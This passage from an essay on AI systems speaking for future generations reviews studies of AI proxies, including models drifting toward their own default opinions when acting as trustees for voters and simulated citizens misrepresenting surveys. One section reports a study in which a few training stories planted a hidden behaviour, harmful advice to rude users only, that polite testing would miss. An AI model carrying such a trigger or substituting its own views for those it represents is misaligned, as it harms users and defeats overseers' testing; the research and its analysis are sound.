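Future people cannot authorise a human or AI proxy or hold either to account, but a human commissioner who misleads the public can lose her reputation or her post. An AI proxy fails the test that Byskov and Hyams propose for representatives, because it has never lived with a flood or a failing water supply. Scheuermann and Aristidou accept that a system can imitate how people speak without understanding the experiences they describe. The model learned from text that past and present people wrote, so it has no special access to what people will value in 2056.

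### Delegates, trustees and the model's own opinions

A proxy for future people has to act as a trustee rather than a delegate. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested language models in both roles for living people. They had GPT-4o write profiles of 100 imaginary American voters, with details such as age, income, religion and party. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then cast these voters' votes on ten contested policies, such as immigration and universal healthcare, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and water fluoridation. Each policy also appeared in a reversed wording.

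In the delegate condition, the model predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee condition, it scored how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that person, from 0 to 100, and a formula combined the scores into a vote. The researchers used two formulas. One takes a score for each of six five-year periods and discounts the later ones:

*U* = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + α³*u*₃ + α⁴*u*₄ + α⁵*u*₅

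The other takes only a short-term and a long-term score:

*U* = α × *u*(short) + (1 − α) × *u*(long)

The symbol α has opposite effects in the two formulas. In the five-year formula, an α of 1 counts all thirty years equally, and an α of 0.9 amounts to a discount rate of about 2.1% a year. In the short-and-long formula, an α of 1 ignores the long term. An official who copied a setting from one formula to the other could reverse the policy she intended.

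One imaginary voter, Maria, is a Republican manager who cares for her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it gave "yes" a short-term score of 55 and a long-term score of 70, and "no" scores of 75 and 50. The two options tie at 62.5 when the short and long term have equal weight (α = 0.5), so the trustee votes "yes", against Maria's predicted wishes, whenever the long term gets more than half the weight.

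Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own opinion of every policy, without giving it a voter profile. They call this opinion the model's default. The table gives the share of votes on contested policies that matched the default.

| Model | As delegate | As trustee, with most weight on the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
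| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

All four models voted closer to their own default views when they were meant to judge someone else's long-term interests. Average support for more immigration, which every model favoured by default, rose from 59% to 92%. The shift was largest for voters who disagreed with the models. Agreement with the default rose from 19% to nearly 62% for Republicans, but fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. It also rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

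On policies with an expert consensus, trustee votes mostly moved closer to the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. This is the best argument for trustees, because a person may be better off with a vote that reflects good evidence. But the models' defaults almost always matched the experts on these policies, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the models reasoned carefully about each voter's interests or just drifted towards their defaults.

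Some votes were unreliable. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted to raise tariffs in 97% of cases and to keep them low in 100%. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the model was not capable enough to give stable scores.

The study used models that are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. It also covered only each voter's own next thirty years, so a cost to Maria's grandchildren would count only if it affected Maria. And because a model invented the voters, there was no real Maria to say whether either vote suited her.

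The difficulty is greater for future people. Fulay and colleagues could detect the shift towards the default only because they had a delegate's prediction to compare it with. Nobody can make that comparison for the household of 2056. If a model favours the rebuild by default and also recommends it on behalf of that household, nobody can tell from the recommendation alone whether the household's circumstances affected it.

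### How researchers check proxies for living people

Living people can correct a proxy that misrepresents them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views, and can join debates while she is away. She can edit or withdraw anything the agent wrote, and a weekly email shows her a recent contribution that may misrepresent her.

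The agents still tended to sound alike. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a debate were, on a scale where 1 means the same. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, and those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. The comparison is tentative because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that a model gives its usual answer when it lacks information about a person, and an agent for the residents of 2056 would have no interview to draw on.

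In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (September 2026) gave six recent models the profiles of Korean citizens and compared their answers with national surveys. In the main test, the answers of 640 simulated citizens differed from the surveys by an average of 29 percentage points within each demographic group. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one group supporting a policy more than another, the simulation got the direction right in only 49. It also made people within a group too similar. Two simulated citizens of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of answers 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real ones.

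They then used a real debate from 2017, in which a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Each model played 498 people, based on survey records of respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The figures below leave out people who chose neither side.

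| | Real panel for resuming | Six models for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 29% to 89% |
| After reading the arguments | 59.3% | 34% to 63% |
| After the debate | 59.2% | 31% to 49% |

The real panel ended with a majority for resuming construction, while all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it. The models gave the real result when asked directly, so a lack of that information doesn't explain the mismatch. The debate also affected the results less than a reader of the transcripts would expect. When agents spoke for three rounds without seeing each other's statements, the final results differed from those of the debates by at most 9 points.

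A city that relied on one of these simulations in 2017 could have discovered its mistake by asking Koreans what they thought. The same mistake in a simulated panel of residents from 2056 could go unnoticed for thirty years. The panel might also hide disagreements among those residents, since the models made living people within a group look far more alike than they are.

Jang and colleagues think AI debates may be more useful for finding arguments than for predicting opinion. The number of distinct reasons their agents gave nearly doubled during a debate, and most agents gave reasons for both sides. The researchers had no benchmark for whether real people would give these reasons, but a city can judge an argument without knowing how many people hold it. For example, an engineer can already check an AI proxy's claim that nobody will be able to repair the control software after 2040.

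Researchers could partly test a proxy's foresight using a past decision. They might train a model only on text written before 1998, describe San Francisco's plan for its new train control system, and ask the model to speak for the passengers of 2026. Passengers could then say whether it had identified the drawbacks that matter to them. An engineer given the same information should also list the drawbacks she foresees, since a proxy that does no better adds little. Failure would be a good reason not to rely on a current model to foresee the concerns of 2056, but success would not prove that it can.

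### Whether a voice from the future changes decisions

Some organisations have already held workshops to represent future generations. EU Policy Lab's *Many futures, many voices* (2026) describes one in which participants looked through backpacks supposedly left behind by citizens of the future and held AI-powered conversations with young Europeans "from the year 2040". MIT GOV/LAB ran a workshop on how AI and civic technology can build consensus on climate policy while including the voices of future generations. Everyone who will be 15 or older in 2040 is already alive, so the organisers of such events could also invite children and compare what they say with what the AI says for them.

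Workshops can show whether participants find such a conversation interesting, but testing whether it changes what they do requires a controlled comparison. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with American parents of children aged 15 or under. One group read a factual report on two possible climates in 2050, one after strong climate policies and one after limited action. Another group read about the same futures in letters GPT-4 wrote as a stranger living in 2050. A third group read letters GPT-4 wrote as the parent's own child, using the child's name, age, gender and location.

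The main analysis covered 1,654 parents. On seven-point scales, parents who read the stranger's letters reported 0.63 points more empathy with people living in 2050 than parents who read the report, and those who read their child's letters reported 0.54 points more. Support for a package of climate policies was almost the same, 0.01 points lower after the stranger's letters and 0.05 lower after the child's. The parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Donations were 3 percentage points higher after the stranger's letters and 4 points higher after the child's, but both differences could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of about 10, so the letters may have had a modest effect on donations.

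As planned, the researchers analysed only parents who had opened both futures. This excluded 31.7% of the 2,422 who had passed the quality checks, probably more from some groups than from others. It left 659 parents given the report, 515 given the stranger's letters and 480 given the child's. If the groups began at about equal size, about 82% of those given the report opened both futures, compared with 64% of those given the stranger's letters and 59% of those given the child's. Parents who finished the letters may have cared more about the future to begin with, which would make the letters look more effective than they were. The empathy result therefore needs as much caution as the others.

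The letters may have had opposing effects. Parents who read them felt better about the good future and worse about the bad one, but they also thought the good future was less likely. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned the analysis that found this, so it is only a possible explanation for why policy support did not change.

Setälä worries that future people are too abstract to arouse empathy. The letters seem to have reduced that problem, but they produced no detectable gain for future people. Kamijo's human representatives had a larger effect in the laboratory, but they joined the deciding group's discussion, whereas the parents read a letter once and answered questions alone.

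Researchers could repeat Kamijo's game, giving some groups a human representative, some an AI system that speaks for later groups but has no vote, and some a printed sheet listing the losses to later groups. If the sheet worked as well as the AI system, a city could use the sheet, which is cheaper and easier to check.

### Whether the proxy speaks for its developer or operator

Suppose the city's AI proxy gives the council a statement that the people of 2056 want the rebuild. An opponent can answer that nobody knows what those people want, and that the statement comes from the model's default opinions, the developer's training or the instructions of the official who set up the proxy. This is a more serious objection to AI proxies than their lack of experience, because someone who already has a say in the dispute may be getting a second one through the proxy.

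Training can change how a model answers questions about the long term. In one experiment from *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one character argued for either safeguarding future generations or helping people alive today. Small details, such as a sweatshirt or a cup, linked the character to a university. When the future-focused characters came from elite universities and the others did not, the trained model gave future-focused answers to 54.8% of open questions about moral priorities, up from 25.2% before training. With the universities swapped, the share was 21.1%.

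When the researchers assigned the universities at random, so that the stories were not meant to favour either side, the model's answers to open questions barely changed, but its probability of choosing a future-focused charity over a present-focused one rose from 16.3% to 69.2%. A developer could therefore unintentionally make a model sound more concerned about future people. The experiment measured only answers to questions, so it does not show how the model would make practical decisions, such as how to run a waterworks.

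An official who tests a proxy before using it may also miss some effects of its training. In another experiment from the same paper, 100 of the 6,000 stories showed a helpful character who gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. An official who asked only polite test questions would not have found this behavior.

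The operator's influence is easier to see because it is in the instructions. *The Empty Chair* (2025) used GPT-4o to add missing perspectives to a discussion of sustainability among students. Its prompt asks for three people whose views are absent and requires at least one to have little interest in sustainability. This is a sensible precaution against a panel of three environmentalists, but if another designer had left the requirement out, the students would have heard from different people.

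A city could answer the objection by using several AI proxies that disagree, but buying models from different companies may not produce disagreement. All four models in Fulay's study had the same default position on seven of the ten contested policies. In Low's study, agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were as similar to one another as the website's own agents were.

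It would be better to give the proxies opposing briefs. Suppose one assumes that incomes will grow by 2% a year until 2056, and the other that they will fall by 1% a year. The patch saves each present household $3,000 but costs each later household an extra $2,500. With η at 1 and no pure time preference, that $2,500 counts as much as $1,380 today under the optimistic brief and $3,380 under the pessimistic one. The optimistic proxy therefore favours the patch, and the pessimistic proxy favours the rebuild. The council can then see that the proxies disagree about economic growth and ask an economist about it.

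But the proxies may not stick to their briefs. In the Korean study, about half of the main model's agents changed sides over three rounds when the prompt didn't remind them of their starting position. In all six models, far fewer changed sides when it did. A city that wants a real contest should repeat each proxy's brief every time it speaks. Veri, in *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes*, suggests a related approach, which is to model AI agents on patterns of reasoning from real citizens' assemblies. Such an agent represents a line of argument, so it doesn't have to play a particular person from 2056.

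Opposing briefs for AI proxies can still leave out an option that nobody thought of, and whoever writes the briefs limits how far the proxies can disagree. The briefs are most useful when the proxies agree despite them. If the optimistic and pessimistic proxies both object to poison in the aquifer, the objection does not depend on the growth forecast.

The city could also publish the model's name and version, the full instructions, the forecasts and the weights, so that an opponent can change an assumption and rerun the analysis. This would reveal most of what the operator did, but not how the developer trained the model. Even a published list of training data might not help, since few readers would guess that a detail such as a character's sweatshirt matters.

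An opponent can learn more by testing the proxy's behaviour. She could first ask the model for its own opinion, as Fulay and colleagues did, and then run the proxy with two very different descriptions of later residents, one in which they are rich and dislike public spending and another in which they are poor and depend on the city's water. If the proxy recommends the rebuild for both, in nearly the same words as the model's own opinion, it is probably not responding to the people it is meant to represent. Rich and poor people both need clean water, so some recommendations should stay the same, and she should also check whether the reasons change.

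The city could limit the proxy to the consultant's role, so that it can argue but not vote. This prevents the developer or operator from gaining an extra seat on the council. It also fits the evidence, because a council can check an argument from an unreliable source and use it if it is good, whereas a vote counts even if the reasons behind it are bad.

The proxy could still gain more influence than it deserves if the council treats its statement as if people not yet born had made it. A more accurate heading for the statement would be "Arguments for later residents, prepared by the waterworks using an AI system". The proxy should also say that the patch would leave each later household paying $2,500 more, rather than "we, the people of 2056, want the rebuild".

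The power to edit the proxy's statement is worth limiting, as is the power to vote. If the waterworks can edit the statement before the council sees it, the official who prefers the patch can remove the strongest objection. The city could instead have a human commissioner control the instructions, publish the unedited output and sign the version that goes to the council. She would not know what the people of 2056 will want either, but she could lose her post for signing a misleading statement.
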